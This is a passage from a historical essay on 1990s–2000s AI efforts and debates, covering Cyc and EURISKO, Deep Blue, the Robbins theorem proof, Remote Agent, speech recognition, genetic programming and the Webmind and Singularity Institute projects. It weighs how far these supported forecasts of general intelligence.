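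EURISKO's gains built on one another only with Lenat's help. He concluded that a computer can't learn much unless it already knows a lot, and in 1984 he left Stanford to build Cyc.

### Opposite lessons from one career

In September 1998, Yudkowsky named EURISKO among the few big wins of AI. Hanson pointed out that Lenat, who wrote EURISKO, had come to believe that researchers had already found most of the big wins and that progress now depended on collecting masses of small pieces of knowledge. Hanson asked, "How can one read Lenat on CYC and get any other impression?"

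Yudkowsky replied, "Lenat's wrong." He wrote that Cyc had "failed all its major goals" and was not making much progress. He accepted that common-sense knowledge might be important, but thought that a semantic net, a web of labelled links between concepts, obviously could not hold it. He thought Lenat had succeeded with one big insight, that heuristics can improve heuristics, and had then failed with many smaller ones.

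Yudkowsky had good grounds to call Cyc a disappointment, because it had missed its target date for learning from text. But to say it had failed at "all its major goals" was too strong, since it had just done fairly well in DARPA's evaluation. Cyc's troubles also didn't show that a mind can manage without a great many small facts. Lenat might have given it too few, or might have stored them in the wrong form, as Yudkowsky himself suggested.

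EURISKO was also weaker evidence for the power of one insight than Yudkowsky claimed. The insight fits in a sentence, but the first attempt to use it failed, and Lenat then spent about six years testing design ideas, many of them small. For instance, he noticed that "the size of ships is large" could mean six different things, including that each ship is big, that there are many ships, and that the program's records about ships take up a lot of memory. He separated these meanings so that the program would not confuse them. Someone who knew only the central idea could not have written EURISKO, and Hanson made the same point about AI in general.

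But Hanson relied heavily on Lenat's own interpretation. Lenat knew the program better than anyone, but he had built only one such system, and he didn't attribute its limits only to a lack of common-sense knowledge. In 1983 he blamed the bugs in its control code partly on "an inadequate mastery of programming". Yudkowsky's codic cortex was supposed to provide that mastery, so he could have argued that EURISKO stalled because it lacked a sense for code, rather than common-sense knowledge of things like peanut butter and tables. He didn't make this argument in the 1998 exchange, but he did use EURISKO to predict where his own design would get stuck. He guessed that a seed AI would have to add new fields of knowledge to get past its first bottleneck, and that this would depend on its skill at designing architecture.

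Three years later, after John Clark wrote that Cyc might help computers with translation and speech recognition, Yudkowsky explained his objection more fully. He wrote that a program with no visual cortex, no concept of redness and no typical image of a ball can parse "the ball is red" correctly and still not understand it. He said Cyc had "a tremendous amount of syntax" but very little meaning. He allowed that it might understand words such as "before" and "cause", which describe relations that a logical network can represent directly. He had defended the same view of concepts against Fehlinger that spring, and it gave him a reason to expect that more assertions of the same kind would not help.

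Academics were divided too. In *CYC* (1997), the philosopher Jack Copeland called the project the most severe test yet of the idea that a machine can be intelligent by manipulating symbols. Benjamin Kuipers, who chaired the computer science department at the University of Texas and had advised the project, told Hiltzik that an encyclopedic store of common sense was "an absolutely critical goal in AI", though he disagreed with parts of Lenat's method. Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, thought intelligence was about making decisions with imperfect knowledge and did not believe it depended on vast numbers of facts.

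Cyc's defenders could explain its slow progress by saying that the benefits would come only after it passed a threshold. Lenat called the first million assertions a "critical mass", after which the program would gather further knowledge by itself. The idea is plausible, since a child who can read learns much faster than one who can't, and a program that understood half of every sentence might get little from a book. But if nobody specifies the threshold, defenders can excuse any failure by saying the program hasn't reached it yet. Lenat deserves credit for giving a number and a date. By 2001, Cyc had more than a million assertions and the date had passed.

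Yudkowsky was in a poor position to mock this argument because his own case also depended on a threshold, a level of skill at redesigning code rather than Lenat's quantity of knowledge. Cyc had attracted $50 million without reaching its threshold, which was a warning to anyone who planned to spend years building towards such a point without knowing where it was.

### Twenty times as many facts

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a 2008 exchange of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky wrote that EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and that Lenat had since been "wasting his life on Cyc". Hanson answered that anyone who admired EURISKO that much should take seriously what Lenat had learned from it, that AI programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. He admitted that Cyc had collected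 only a small fraction of common sense and gave little cause to expect human-level AI soon.

Yudkowsky proposed testing a program by replacing every English name in it with a random string of letters and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue would play chess as well as before, whereas Cyc might be able to count and check some simple logic. He called the rest of Cyc's knowledge "fake". Hanson objected that replacing every word a person hears would also destroy that person's ability to converse. That is true, but the person would still recognise a ball on seeing one, and Yudkowsky thought Cyc lacked this link to the world.

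Hanson also expected that serious AI projects would want to import Cyc's knowledge if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat thought. The language models of the 2020s instead got their general knowledge from enormous amounts of text. Somebody put Pratt's 1994 questions to one of these models, ChatGPT. In *AI humor of the day*, a thread on a programming forum, one reader laughed at ChatGPT's statement that San Francisco is not west of New York. Another mistook the answers for Cyc's from 1994 and thought them "pretty impressive". Lenat was right that machines need a great deal of everyday knowledge, but wrong that people would have to enter the first million facts before a machine could learn from reading. Yudkowsky's claim that an AI needs a visual cortex also looks doubtful, at least for using words such as "red" sensibly, since the early models behind ChatGPT learned from text alone.

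In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) agreed wholeheartedly with Lenat that AI needs a lot of built-in knowledge of the world. Wolfram also recalled that Lenat had at first thought the main problem was the search for correct inferences. Pratt had watched Cyc struggle with that kind of search in 1994.

Liu's *Cyc* (2025) was much harsher. By then the project had used 2,000 person-years and $200 million and accumulated 30 million rules, about twenty times as many as in 2001. Liu found that it had failed to reach "intellectual maturity" and that there was no evidence of its general intelligence, partly because Cycorp was so secretive. In the extract in Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Liu adds that Lenat repeatedly predicted an imminent breakthrough, which never came. That the number of rules grew about twentyfold without a breakthrough is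 much stronger evidence against Lenat's threshold than the critics of 2001 had, though it applies only to knowledge stored the way Cyc stored it.

Some researchers still want a successor to Cyc. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that the goal of a comprehensive, multi-purpose store of knowledge like Cyc "still persists in AI". They planned for a community to build it, and the paper itself has more than thirty authors.

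## Recent AI successes cited as signs of progress

Between 1996 and 1999, computer programs made headlines by proving a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years, beating the world chess champion, taking dictation and running a spacecraft. Each program did one difficult task well, and none had general intelligence, but some members of the Extropians list who expected general intelligence soon treated these successes as evidence that it was getting closer.

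### Chess by calculation

Deep Blue followed possible moves and replies many steps ahead, scored the resulting positions, and picked the move that left it best placed against the best replies. It played Kasparov over six games in May 1997. Menzies (2003) recounts in *21st-Century AI* that Kasparov won the first game, lost the second, drew the next three and lost the last. He had beaten an earlier version in 1996, which examined about 100 million positions a second, half as many as its successor. Kasparov could evaluate about three a second, according to a description that Snyder forwarded to the list in *FYI:w00f*.

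In June 1997 a member of the Extropians list, citing the doubling of Deep Blue's speed between matches, argued that people knew roughly how a human-level machine would have to associate sights, sounds and memories, and lacked only a computer with enough "oomph". But IBM's team had also spent months between the matches teaching Deep Blue more about chess. And while a chess program can use extra speed to look further ahead, nobody had a comparable method for turning speed into an understanding of ordinary life.

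Yudkowsky also drew a lesson from Deep Blue, though more cautiously. In September 1999 he explained why a simple self-improving program by Mike Perry had got stuck, as EURISKO had. He argued that extra speed only gave Perry's program the same results sooner, whereas in Deep Blue it brought "a qualitative change in the kind of thought". He called this property scalability and said a seed AI would also need generality and circularity. By circularity he meant that the whole mind should work on improving one part that operates very differently from the whole. He thought EURISKO's rules for making improvements were too similar to the rules they improved, and that both were too simple.

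By May 2000 Yudkowsky was using Deep Blue mainly as an example of what a mind is not. He wrote that it "doesn't notice what it sees", because it scored each board separately and would miss a pattern that recurred across thousands of them. Kasparov won games by noticing such patterns. Douglas Hofstadter had once explained grandmasters' superiority similarly, saying that they see a board in "chunks". After rereading Hofstadter's passage in 1999, Cameron Reilly asked the list whether Deep Blue's builders had done anything besides increase the amount of calculation.

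Most commentators did not think Deep Blue's 1997 chess win was a sign of progress in AI. *Fool's mate*, published in The Economist's issue of 3 May 1997, before anyone knew the result, mocked the idea that a win would be a leap forward for AI. A set of questions and answers, apparently IBM's own, answers "no" to whether Deep Blue uses artificial intelligence. It appears in *11.0017 Deep Blue and human intelligence*, a posting to the Humanist email list. According to American Heritage, most people soon saw the win as proof only that chess could be reduced to a mass of calculations.

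Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, thought Deep Blue's blind calculation was the wrong reason to dismiss it. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) argued that any real explanation of intelligence has to build it out of steps that are not intelligent themselves, and that a neuron is as blind as a chip. When people told him that grandmasters do not examine 200 million positions a second, he asked how they knew, since people are unaware of most of what their brains do. He agreed that Deep Blue was unintelligent, but because it was so narrow. It couldn't recognise a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game it had just won. He also admitted that a year earlier he had told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players.

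His distinction affects how to judge the match. If calculation could never amount to thought, no progress in computing would bring general intelligence closer. If the problem was that the program was too narrow, a broader one might still be possible, though the match gave no hint of how to build it. The match did show that an expert could badly underestimate progress on a well-defined task. *The implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (1997) includes the reaction of the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, who was stunned by the result but thought a human defeat inevitable, "whether the date was 1997 or 2007".

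Some admirers of Deep Blue complained that critics kept changing what counted as AI. A contributor to *11.0028 Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI*, also on the Humanist list, agreed that people stop calling a field AI once AI succeeds in it. He still thought the victory insignificant by itself, because an electric drill also beats any human at what it was made for.

### A theorem and a spacecraft

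Lyle Burkhead, who would later dismiss Yudkowsky's dates, told the list about another success in December 1996. Burkhead (1996), in *breakthrough in AI*, reported that a program had settled a question that the mathematician Herbert Robbins raised in the 1930s. It concerned Boolean algebra, which obeys the ordinary laws of "and", "or" and "not". Robbins suspected that three equations were enough to guarantee all those laws. If + stands for "or" and n for "not", two of the equations say that the order and grouping of terms joined by + make no difference. The third is

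n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

Robbins could not prove his conjecture. The logician Alfred Tarski also worked on it and gave it to students and visitors to try. On 2 October 1996, William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory ran the problem on EQP, a program he had written, which produced a proof eight days later. EQP started from the opposite of the conjecture and derived one equation after another by replacing expressions with equal ones until it reached a contradiction.

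The proof relied on human work. Veroff (2002), in *Robbins Algebra*, notes that McCune's proof established a condition already known to be sufficient. A mathematician had worked out by hand that the rest of the result follows if some C and D exist for which n(C + D) = n(C), so EQP had to show only that they exist. McCune had also made many runs and adjusted the search between them.

Burkhead stressed that this was no toy problem, but he gave reasons not to make too much of the result. Boolean algebra is easier for a machine than most mathematics, and EQP had not thought of the conjecture itself. He also saw "nothing recursive about this", since the Argonne programs did not write the next generation of programs and their makers weren't trying to get them to. He would have preferred a workbench that helped mathematicians as a word processor helps writers. His point about recursion came almost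 two years before the first version of CaTAI, and it applies to every success in this group, because a program can surpass Tarski on one problem without being any use for improving programs.

McDermott also mentioned the Argonne proof, grouping it with computer chess and speech recognition as the result of many small improvements. He saw "no big breakthroughs on the horizon". If he was right about how AI advances, these successes were discouraging for a small team, because each had built up slowly through work on one narrow task.

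On 17 May 1999 NASA's Remote Agent program took command of Deep Space 1, a probe nearly 120 million kilometres from Earth. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which ran the mission, suggested in *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command* that this might be "one giant leap for computer-kind". Controllers normally send a spacecraft detailed instructions, and if something goes wrong, it shuts down what it can and waits. They gave Remote Agent only general goals. Using a description of the spacecraft that engineers had written, it drew up its own plan, sent the commands and looked for the cause when a device malfunctioned.

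Within a day the program had started the ion engine and failed to turn it off. Engineers paused the test with 70% of the objectives met, as McHale reported in a military electronics magazine, and traced the failure to a bug. They devised a second experiment for the remaining objectives and ran it the same week. MIT Technology Review reported that the program was in control for a total of 35 hours.

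The comparison with human-level AI came from the press. CNN's *The Real HAL* (2000) named Remote Agent as the nearest thing to HAL, the talking computer in the film *2001*, and said it could "think for itself". A member forwarded the article to the Extropians list on 1 January 2001. In the article, Marc Rayman, the mission's chief engineer, described one of four failures that controllers had simulated. When Remote Agent could not switch off a device, it tried again, then made a new plan that allowed for the device staying on. Its first plan had also surprised the controllers, because conditions on board differed from those they had assumed.

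A fixed list of commands could not have provided this useful flexibility. But Remote Agent could reason only about the devices and faults in its description, and somebody would have had to write a new description for another spacecraft. CNN itself conceded that no computer had HAL's abilities. When members of the list heard in May 2001 about JPL software that would command a mission, one called it, perhaps mockingly, the most advanced use of AI ever. Doug Jones, a rocket engineer, replied, "I'm underwhelmed," and said that fault-tolerant control software had been around for quite some time and that NASA's publicists exaggerated.

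### Machines that take dictation

Speech recognition was the success that ordinary people could buy. In January 1997 the programs on sale could recognize more than 60,000 words, but users had to pause after each one. The journalist Simson Garfinkel (1997) explained in *Happy Birthday, HAL* that the programs used the pauses to find where a word began and ended, then looked up its sound in a phonetic dictionary. They used a little grammar to choose among the candidates, such as "write" and "right". Makers expected to need two or three years to bring out programs that could follow continuous speech, but Dragon Systems released one that summer.

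Progress after that was quick. In *Let's Talk!*, Gross, Judge and colleagues (1998) credited IBM's researchers with speech-recognition programs that were more than 95% accurate, though at exactly 95% a 300-word page still has 15 wrong words. The Los Angeles Times (1998) reviewer had found many mistakes in the first version of Dragon's program but judged the third "finally ready for prime time". Salon's writer (1999) lacked the patience to use such a program, but reported that stores sold about 200,000 copies in 1997 and more than 522,000 in the first ten months or so of 1999.

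In November 1999 Spike Jones used a dictation program to write a message to the Extropians list, which included the sentence "This message is being generated on it area." He called the program the coolest toy he had received in a long time, and Amara Graps agreed that the technology had come a long way in five years.

Most of these programs relied on hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the audible result of a hidden sequence of sounds. The program learns how likely each sound is to follow another and how each tends to be heard, then looks for the words most likely to have produced the recording. It does this without using the words' meaning, so it can type phrases such as "on it area" that a typist who understood English would not. In 1998, Yudkowsky had cited voice recognition as a field that improves slowly because its principles are right and it lacks only computing power. On that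 view, better dictation was just further evidence that computers were getting faster.

Yudkowsky was far more excited by a press release from the University of Southern California, which he sent to the list on 1 October 1999. In *Transhuman speech processing*, Yudkowsky (1999) quoted its claim that Theodore Berger and Jim-Shih Liaw had built the first machine to recognise spoken words better than people. Their neural network had only 11 neurons and 30 links. In an ordinary network of the time, signals between units varied in strength, but their timing carried no meaning. Berger and Liaw's units imitated cells in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, and responded to the interval between pulses. Two pulses a certain time apart would excite a unit, while a shorter or longer gap would inhibit it. Training adjusted the timing of the links.

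The university said the network could recognize words in random noise that had 1,000 times their amplitude. It got 60% right against background voices 560 times as strong as the target, while human listeners did no better than chance.

Yudkowsky took this as confirmation that the units in ordinary neural networks are "*nothing* like actual neurons". Robert Bradbury, another member, reasoned in *Brains & semiconductirs* (1999) that an artificial brain built on the same principle could be much faster than anyone would expect from the speed of its parts, because electronic pulses can be far shorter than those in nerves. Salon also mentioned Berger, as a researcher whose breakthroughs promised "astonishingly accurate results in the near future".

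These claims rested on a test with "just a few spoken words". A listener who knows that the word is one of five can guess correctly 20% of the time and only needs to hear what distinguishes those five, whereas a dictation program had to choose among tens of thousands. Beating people at recognizing a handful of words through noise was a striking result if it held up, but the task was even narrower than chess, and eleven neurons that could do it were no evidence about a brain.

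### Koza's invention machine

The boldest inference from a specialised success concerned John Koza's genetic programming, an evolutionary algorithm that breeds new computer programs by exchanging pieces of code between the better performers. To design a circuit, Koza evolved programs that gave instructions for building one and scored the results in simulation, whereas Thompson had tested his evolved circuit on a real chip. The method had produced filters, a frequency-measuring circuit and a 60-decibel amplifier, among others listed in Koza's *List Of Publications*.

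Koza called a result "human-competitive" only if it met one of eight criteria that ignored whether a machine had produced it. Being interesting to AI researchers was not enough. By 2000 he and his colleagues counted 24 such results. Fifteen involved inventions that people had already patented. Six of these infringed the patents, and nine did the same job in a new way. One result improved on a patented invention. Koza's company, Genetic Programming Inc., suggested that genetic programming might serve as an "invention machine".

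In September 2000 Samantha Atkins, a member of the Extropians list, objected to talk of what a seed AI would do for humanity. "A design does not a working system make," she wrote. J. R. Molloy answered, "I surmise that the Seed has been planted," and cited the 24 results.

Patents are a better test than most in AI, because an examiner who has never heard of genetic programming has already judged the invention new and useful. Genetic programming also writes programs, so part of Burkhead's objection to EQP does not apply to it. But it produced designs for filters and amplifiers, not improved versions of itself. People chose each problem, supplied the components and decided how to score the candidates. The company's new cluster of 1,000 processors, each running at 350 MHz, could run at about 350,000 MIPS, assuming one instruction per cycle. That is about a third of 1% of Moravec's estimate for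 a brain.

Leitl expected AI to come from evolution, but ten days before Molloy's message he had called Koza's work the "(pathetic) state of the art". He allowed that some of the achievements were "pretty nifty". He thought the field was stuck at a stage before cyanobacteria, mainly because computer scientists ignored what biologists knew about evolution. Daniel Ust, who quoted him, agreed that the practical uses were arcane. The method worked on engineering problems that people had already put into equations, such as the shape of a propeller blade, and Ust knew of nobody who had built a viable business on it.

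These programs did at least refute the argument that a computer can only be as clever as its programmer. When someone asked about this in 1997, Sandberg called it a surprisingly common fallacy. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had long since become much better at the game than Samuel, and Sandberg's own neural networks sometimes found solutions he had not thought of.

### The builders' older heroes

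Yudkowsky never rested his case on Deep Blue, so proving that it was narrow did not refute him. His 1998 list of AI's "few big wins" included no recent successes. HEARSAY II, David Marr's theory of vision and EURISKO dated from the 1970s and early 1980s, and neural networks were older. He chose them for their ideas. From HEARSAY II, he took the principle of many small procedures that all read and change a common store of data. From Marr, he took the idea that vision finds simple features in an image and builds complex ones from them. From neural networks, he took the idea of capturing a pattern in many small trainable parts.

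Hofstadter and his student Melanie Mitchell built Copycat, the newest of the five, to solve analogies between strings of letters. If abc changes to abd, what should ijk change to? Most people say ijl, because they see the change as replacing the last letter with its successor. The string iijjkk is harder. A literal program would answer iijjkl, but people usually treat each pair as a unit and answer iijjll. Copycat used many small pieces of code, running partly at random, instead of a fixed procedure. They detected letters that were the same or adjacent in the alphabet and formed tentative links and groups. Groups that fitted together grew stronger until one reading of the strings prevailed, and the program might give a different answer on another run.

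Copycat worked only with the 26 letters of the alphabet, so its abilities were even narrower than Deep Blue's. Yudkowsky valued it as a small working model of how a mind perceives that two things are alike, an ability people use everywhere. That is a sensible reason to study Copycat, but it is weaker as evidence that general intelligence was near, since ideas this good had been available for years and no one had built a mind from them. His argument therefore depended on his own design supplying what was missing.

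### The moon programme in 1960

Franklin Wayne Poley, who had co-written a psychology textbook in 1976, made the most explicit attempt to add the successes together. In September 2000 he was preparing a television programme in Vancouver on the state of AI. Finney had told him that only "a small but vocal minority" of the list expected AI to surpass people within a decade, and that more would accept Moravec's dates of 2030 to 2040. Poley replied by suggesting 2001.

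Poley argued that AI stood where the moon programme had stood in 1960. Engineers knew which inventions they still lacked and could reasonably assume that they would make them, so most of what remained was a matter of scale and money. He measured AI's progress against 19 primary mental abilities that psychologists had identified with intelligence tests. A person's scores on all 19 give a good estimate of general intelligence. He judged that machines already beat people at arithmetic, logic, memory and many visual tasks, and could spell and give definitions. Only four areas might need something new: recognising speech in noise, picking out objects in a cluttered scene, conversation, and answering questions about a text. He saw significant progress in all four, and thought a secret project might already have finished the work.

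Atkins answered, "Not on this planet." Nobody could satisfactorily explain how people form concepts and build more abstract ones from them, and no program could learn in a fully general way. Many experts also thought human-level AI needed computing power much closer to the brain's. She did not believe anyone would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project that had no clear deliverables and depended on several theoretical breakthroughs.

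Poley dismissed concept formation as the sort of vague notion that had held psychology back before intelligence tests. He wanted results and did not care how a machine got them. His example was his $5 calculator, which was excellent at arithmetic. He asked for a first-grade reading passage for which nobody could program questions and correct answers. If there was none, programmers could go on to second grade. He quoted the behaviourist B. F. Skinner: "If it can be verbalized it can be programmed." Atkins refused to discuss Skinner, which did not answer the point, but she responded better to Poley's belief that specialists could say exactly what they still needed. She wrote that they could do so only in areas they already understood fairly well. In harder areas, they did not know what the parts were or how they fitted together.

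The comparison with the moon fails because nobody could calculate how far a program that answered first-grade questions was from one that understood what it read. Engineers in 1960, by contrast, had put satellites into orbit and could calculate the thrust needed to reach the moon.

A subtler problem is that the intelligence tests are less informative about machines than about people. People who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Psychologists infer general intelligence from this pattern, which lets them use a few scores to predict how someone will handle an untested task. Machines do not show this pattern. Poley's calculator would beat a genius at arithmetic and score zero on everything else. If engineers wrote 19 separate programs, each better than people at one ability, the programs would together pass every test, but their scores would not predict performance on a twentieth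 task. Marvin Minsky, the MIT researcher with whom Poley had been corresponding, had objected that the tests do not deal with "underlying structures". Poley conceded this and thought it did not matter, but a person's scores are informative because of that structure.

Even if Poley's argument had been convincing, it would have done little to support Yudkowsky's project, because Poley was imagining a budget like the moon programme's.

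Simson Garfinkel had found the same gap when he compared the technology of 1997 with HAL. Researchers could build a separate vision system for each thing HAL does in the film, but no single system that did them all. Takeo Kanade, who directed the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, told him that a program could recognise a particular helmet but not "'helmet' in general". Garfinkel began his article expecting real breakthroughs in five to ten years, and ended it doubting that anyone would build a sentient machine within thirty years.

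In a 1999 lecture that Menzies quotes, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson warned that success could split the field, because each practical application drew a part of AI towards a neighbouring discipline, such as statistics or control engineering. He thought people might eventually ask why AI was a separate field at all. Menzies was less worried because he thought the goal of human-level intelligence would hold researchers together.

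Yudkowsky did not think that specialised programs alone would add up to a mind, but he did think a mind needed many specialised parts, which he called domdules. He wrote in 1999 that thinking about things in general takes "lots of special-purpose code", since a mind needs a great many intuitions before it can find an analogy for whatever it meets. Programs such as Deep Blue, EQP and Remote Agent were some evidence that people could build parts as capable as domdules, but no evidence about the shared model of the world that was to connect them. Those programs worked without such a model, and Yudkowsky had not yet built one. In 2026 a single general-purpose AI model can converse, answer questions about texts and pictures, write programs and prove theorems much harder than the Robbins conjecture. Developers made such models by training large networks on vast amounts of data, not by joining specialised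 programs.

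## What the small projects built and said of one another

Webmind went further than Yudkowsky in testing whether specialised parts could share one model of the world. All the parts of its AI Engine worked on a single large network of data, and by 2001 the program ran. A week after the company closed, Goertzel (2001) gave a frank account of the work in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*.

### Four years of code

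Goertzel had written a first prototype in 1994, in a programming language he called beautiful and "fantastically inefficient". The prototype did little except use up the computer's memory. In April 1997 he started again in Java. In an early text, quoted in the blog post *webmind is terrible thing to waste* (2008), he had promised to put a prototype on his website in the middle of that year.

The engine stored knowledge as nodes and links. A node might represent a text, a concept, a series of prices or a small program, and a link represented a relation between nodes, such as similarity. In *The Webmind AI Engine*, Goertzel (2001) described several processes that worked on this network at once. One passed activation along the links, so that the neighbours of an important node became important too and got more of the processor's time. Another looked for logical relations between important nodes.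 Such a process can infer from "birds fly" and "flying objects can fall" that birds can fall, even if the system has no record of a falling bird. Other processes merged or split nodes to form new concepts and deleted those that proved useless. Goertzel thought the trickiest task was learning new "schema", the small programs that governed what the engine did.

An early version with a few kinds of node found correlations between the news and the financial markets, but the team realised that a smart system would need billions of nodes. In 1999 they divided the engine into modules for reasoning, language, evolutionary learning and feelings, and Goertzel believed that real intelligence was "just around the corner". But the code could not handle the growing complexity. Programmers in Brazil rewrote the core from scratch in late 1999 and early 2000, led by Cassio Pennachin, whom Goertzel had hired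 as a 21-year-old student.

The engine also learned language poorly from raw text, so the team gave it linguists' databases of rules. To let it learn from experience as well, they designed Baby Webmind, an interface through which people would teach the engine while it handled computer files. They hoped the engine would understand "moving to a new house" by comparing it with moving a file to another directory. In April 2001 this part did not yet work.

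At the start of 2001 the team completed version 0.5, the first to run all the modules together across many machines. It had two serious faults. Its behaviour depended on hundreds of parameters, such as how speculative its reasoning should be, and these affected one another, so nobody could sensibly tune them one at a time. It also ran hundreds of times too slowly for anyone to teach it seriously, which made tuning even harder because each new setting needed a long test.

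The system contained more than 750,000 lines of Java. One of the Brazilian engineers then rewrote the most critical parts of its thought process in about 5,000 lines of C. Most of the Java was still useful for jobs such as balancing work between machines. Goertzel expected the new design to be several orders of magnitude faster, which would be enough to start teaching the system. The new core gives only limited support to the small-team claim. One person can write 5,000 lines, but Goertzel said that the team had needed years of research to find out which lines to write, and nobody had yet shown that a mind would result.

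Goertzel said he had "a wonderful ¾ finished thinking machine" but did not explain how he measured the fraction. It may have been a fair or even modest estimate of how much of the planned code was written, since he reported that nearly all of it existed by the end of 2000. But there was little evidence that the system was three-quarters of the way to intelligence. Goertzel's theory held that intelligence emerges from the combination of processes, yet he admitted in his companion article that the team had been unable to test all the processes "in realistic situations, or in interesting combinations", because the system was too inefficient. The team had therefore not run the most important experiment. Goertzel had also thought he was almost finished in 1999 and again in late 2000.

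Goertzel imagined a dialogue between investors and a team that runs out of money just before it puts the nosecone on the world's first rocket. The investors object, "It doesn't fly," and the engineers answer, "It isn't finished yet." The comparison is too favourable to Webmind, because engineers can fire a rocket motor on the ground and measure its thrust before the rocket is finished. Webmind's nearest equivalent to such a test was its products. Goertzel wrote that its document classifier was 98% accurate where competitors managed 40–60%, but he did not describe how this was tested, and the classifier did not run directly on Webmind's engine.

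Even so, his forecasts got bolder. In October 2000 Goertzel had posted to SL4 an extract from a forthcoming book, which said that Webminds might be able to rewrite their own Java code "in a decade or so". In April 2001 he expected to finish the first full version within 18 to 24 months of finding new money, and to have it rewriting its own source code a couple of years later, or by about 2005. Webmind's closing notice had not mentioned rapid self-improvement, but Goertzel now wrote that it could set off the Singularity. The extract may have been some months old when he posted it, but the main thing the team had learned about the engine since then was that it was too slow to teach.

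At its peak, the team working on the engine had 50 scientists and engineers, far more than the two full-time developers Yudkowsky had once budgeted for. Two members of the staff thought the design was too complicated and left to build simpler thinking machines by themselves. One went home to Bulgaria and gave himself three months to do it. Both had seen 50 people fail to finish the engine, and they blamed its design rather than the idea that a few people could build a thinking machine.

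### Wang's deadlines and Voss's percentages

Pei Wang, Webmind's first paid employee and its director of research, brought his own half-finished AI system, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), to the company. Goertzel took many ideas from NARS and called it his second favourite AI system. Wang defined intelligence as the ability to work and adapt "with insufficient knowledge and resources". In Goertzel's summary, an intelligent system has limited memory and computing power and must handle tasks that can arrive at any moment, each with a deadline. It has to guess when it cannot be certain, accept new knowledge even if this conflicts with its existing knowledge, and reorganise itself based on experience.

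This standard excludes much of what people then called AI. McCune's theorem prover, for instance, started from fixed equations and could search for eight days, so it never had to rely on plausible guesses. Goertzel's own definition, "the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment", concerned only behaviour. He thought the two definitions were closely related, because any physical system that achieved such goals would have to work within limits of time and memory.

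Both men's definitions made speed part of intelligence, which counts against the claim that Webmind was three-quarters finished. Goertzel treated the slowness of version 0.5 as an engineering problem to solve after the conceptual work. But if a mind must cope with deadlines, a program hundreds of times too slow to teach does not yet meet the definition, and the shortcuts needed to make it fast enough may turn out to be most of the design.

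According to Goertzel, Peter Voss thought so few people were trying to build general intelligence because 80% of people in AI did not want to work on it, and journals and funders pushed 80% of the rest into other work. He thought that 80% of those who did work on it had mistaken premises, and that nearly all the others lacked resources. By his estimates, of every 1,000 people in AI, 200 wanted to work on general intelligence, 40 did, and 8 of those had sound premises.

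The figures are rhetorical. The first two steps describe careers and incentives, which someone could have checked with a survey. The third depends on knowing which premises are correct, and nobody could know that before one of the projects succeeded. Voss's account also lets a builder explain decades of failure without concluding that the problem is very hard.

Goertzel judged other projects in the same way. He thought that Cog, a robot project at MIT, might succeed "only after decades", because it began with animal-like perception and movement. He thought that SOAR, a problem-solving program begun by Allen Newell, had retreated into testing theories of narrow skills. An Israeli company was trying to build a conversational program, and he saw its "very small team" as a weakness. He saw "simply no evidence that anyone else has a serious and comprehensive design". He did not list the Singularity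 Institute among his rivals, although he had read CaTAI 2.2 by the previous October.

### An institute with documents

The Singularity Institute had built much less than Webmind. In the summer of 2001, its *proj overview* (2001) still described its main software project, the programming language Flare, as "a proposal". Flare would represent both programs and their data in XML, a text format that labels every piece of information and lets anyone add notes. In *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched* (2001), Yudkowsky told KurzweilAI that existing tools were inadequate and that Flare would let an AI examine and "tinker with its own source code".

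Yudkowsky's design attracted readers but no collaborators. In 2000 he complained that few people had shown they understood CaTAI and that he had yet to see anyone extend it to areas he had not covered. He took this as a sad fact about his readers. It could equally mean that the document contained too little for others to build on, which would be a problem for a design meant for a team to carry out.

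Two weeks after the Flare announcement, Yudkowsky (2001) listed in *Milestones for GISAI* the steps by which he would judge progress on his design, *General Intelligence and Seed AI*. First the parts had to work separately. Then they had to produce one "choreographed" thought, which the programmers would plan in advance but the system would carry out with general machinery rather than code written for that thought.

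After that, the programmers would write a symbol for "three billiard balls" by hand and work up to "three sets of four billiard balls", then to "three" and "number". Next they would delete a symbol and see whether the AI could form it again, at first with their guidance and later in a simulated world where the idea was obviously useful. Other steps covered combining symbols into thoughts and letting one thought set off the next. Yudkowsky guessed that the AI could learn tic-tac-toe once it had real sequences of thoughts, even if programmers had supplied most of their structure.

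This was the most specific plan any of the builders gave for testing a partial mind, but he still had far to go. He said he had left out "quite a few things" that had to happen before the first two milestones, and the Institute was still designing the language in which it hoped to write them. Yet in the same message he wrote that he already knew how to build enough to bring about a takeoff, and was unsure only whether all of it was necessary.

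In January 2002 Yudkowsky told a correspondent that a general intelligence would have few useful intermediate stages. A crude stage might be a system in which "the modules are talking to each other" without doing anything interesting. He said that anything a team could sell after six months would be a toy that led away from the goal, but added that Voss and Goertzel might have different goals and therefore different plans.

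Webmind's experience partly supports Yudkowsky's view, since its best products used parts of the engine and did little to make the engine think. His description of a crude general intelligence also fits version 0.5 rather well. But a project that will never work can go through a stage where its modules exchange messages and nothing interesting happens, and Yudkowsky gave no way to tell at that stage whether a project would eventually work.

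### Compliments between rivals

Yudkowsky first judged Webmind in March 1999, after Alexander Chislenko asked the Extropians list for a review of Goertzel's book *Wild Computing*. Chislenko joked that he wanted a positive one because "Ben is my boss!" Yudkowsky answered that Webmind looked very like his own best idea of an AI architecture from two or three years earlier, and added, "I don't get much more complimentary than that!" His earlier idea used nodes that acted on other nodes, with some rules of thumb to judge how well the others worked. Although Yudkowsky had no program of his own, his praise implied that Goertzel was two or three years behind him.

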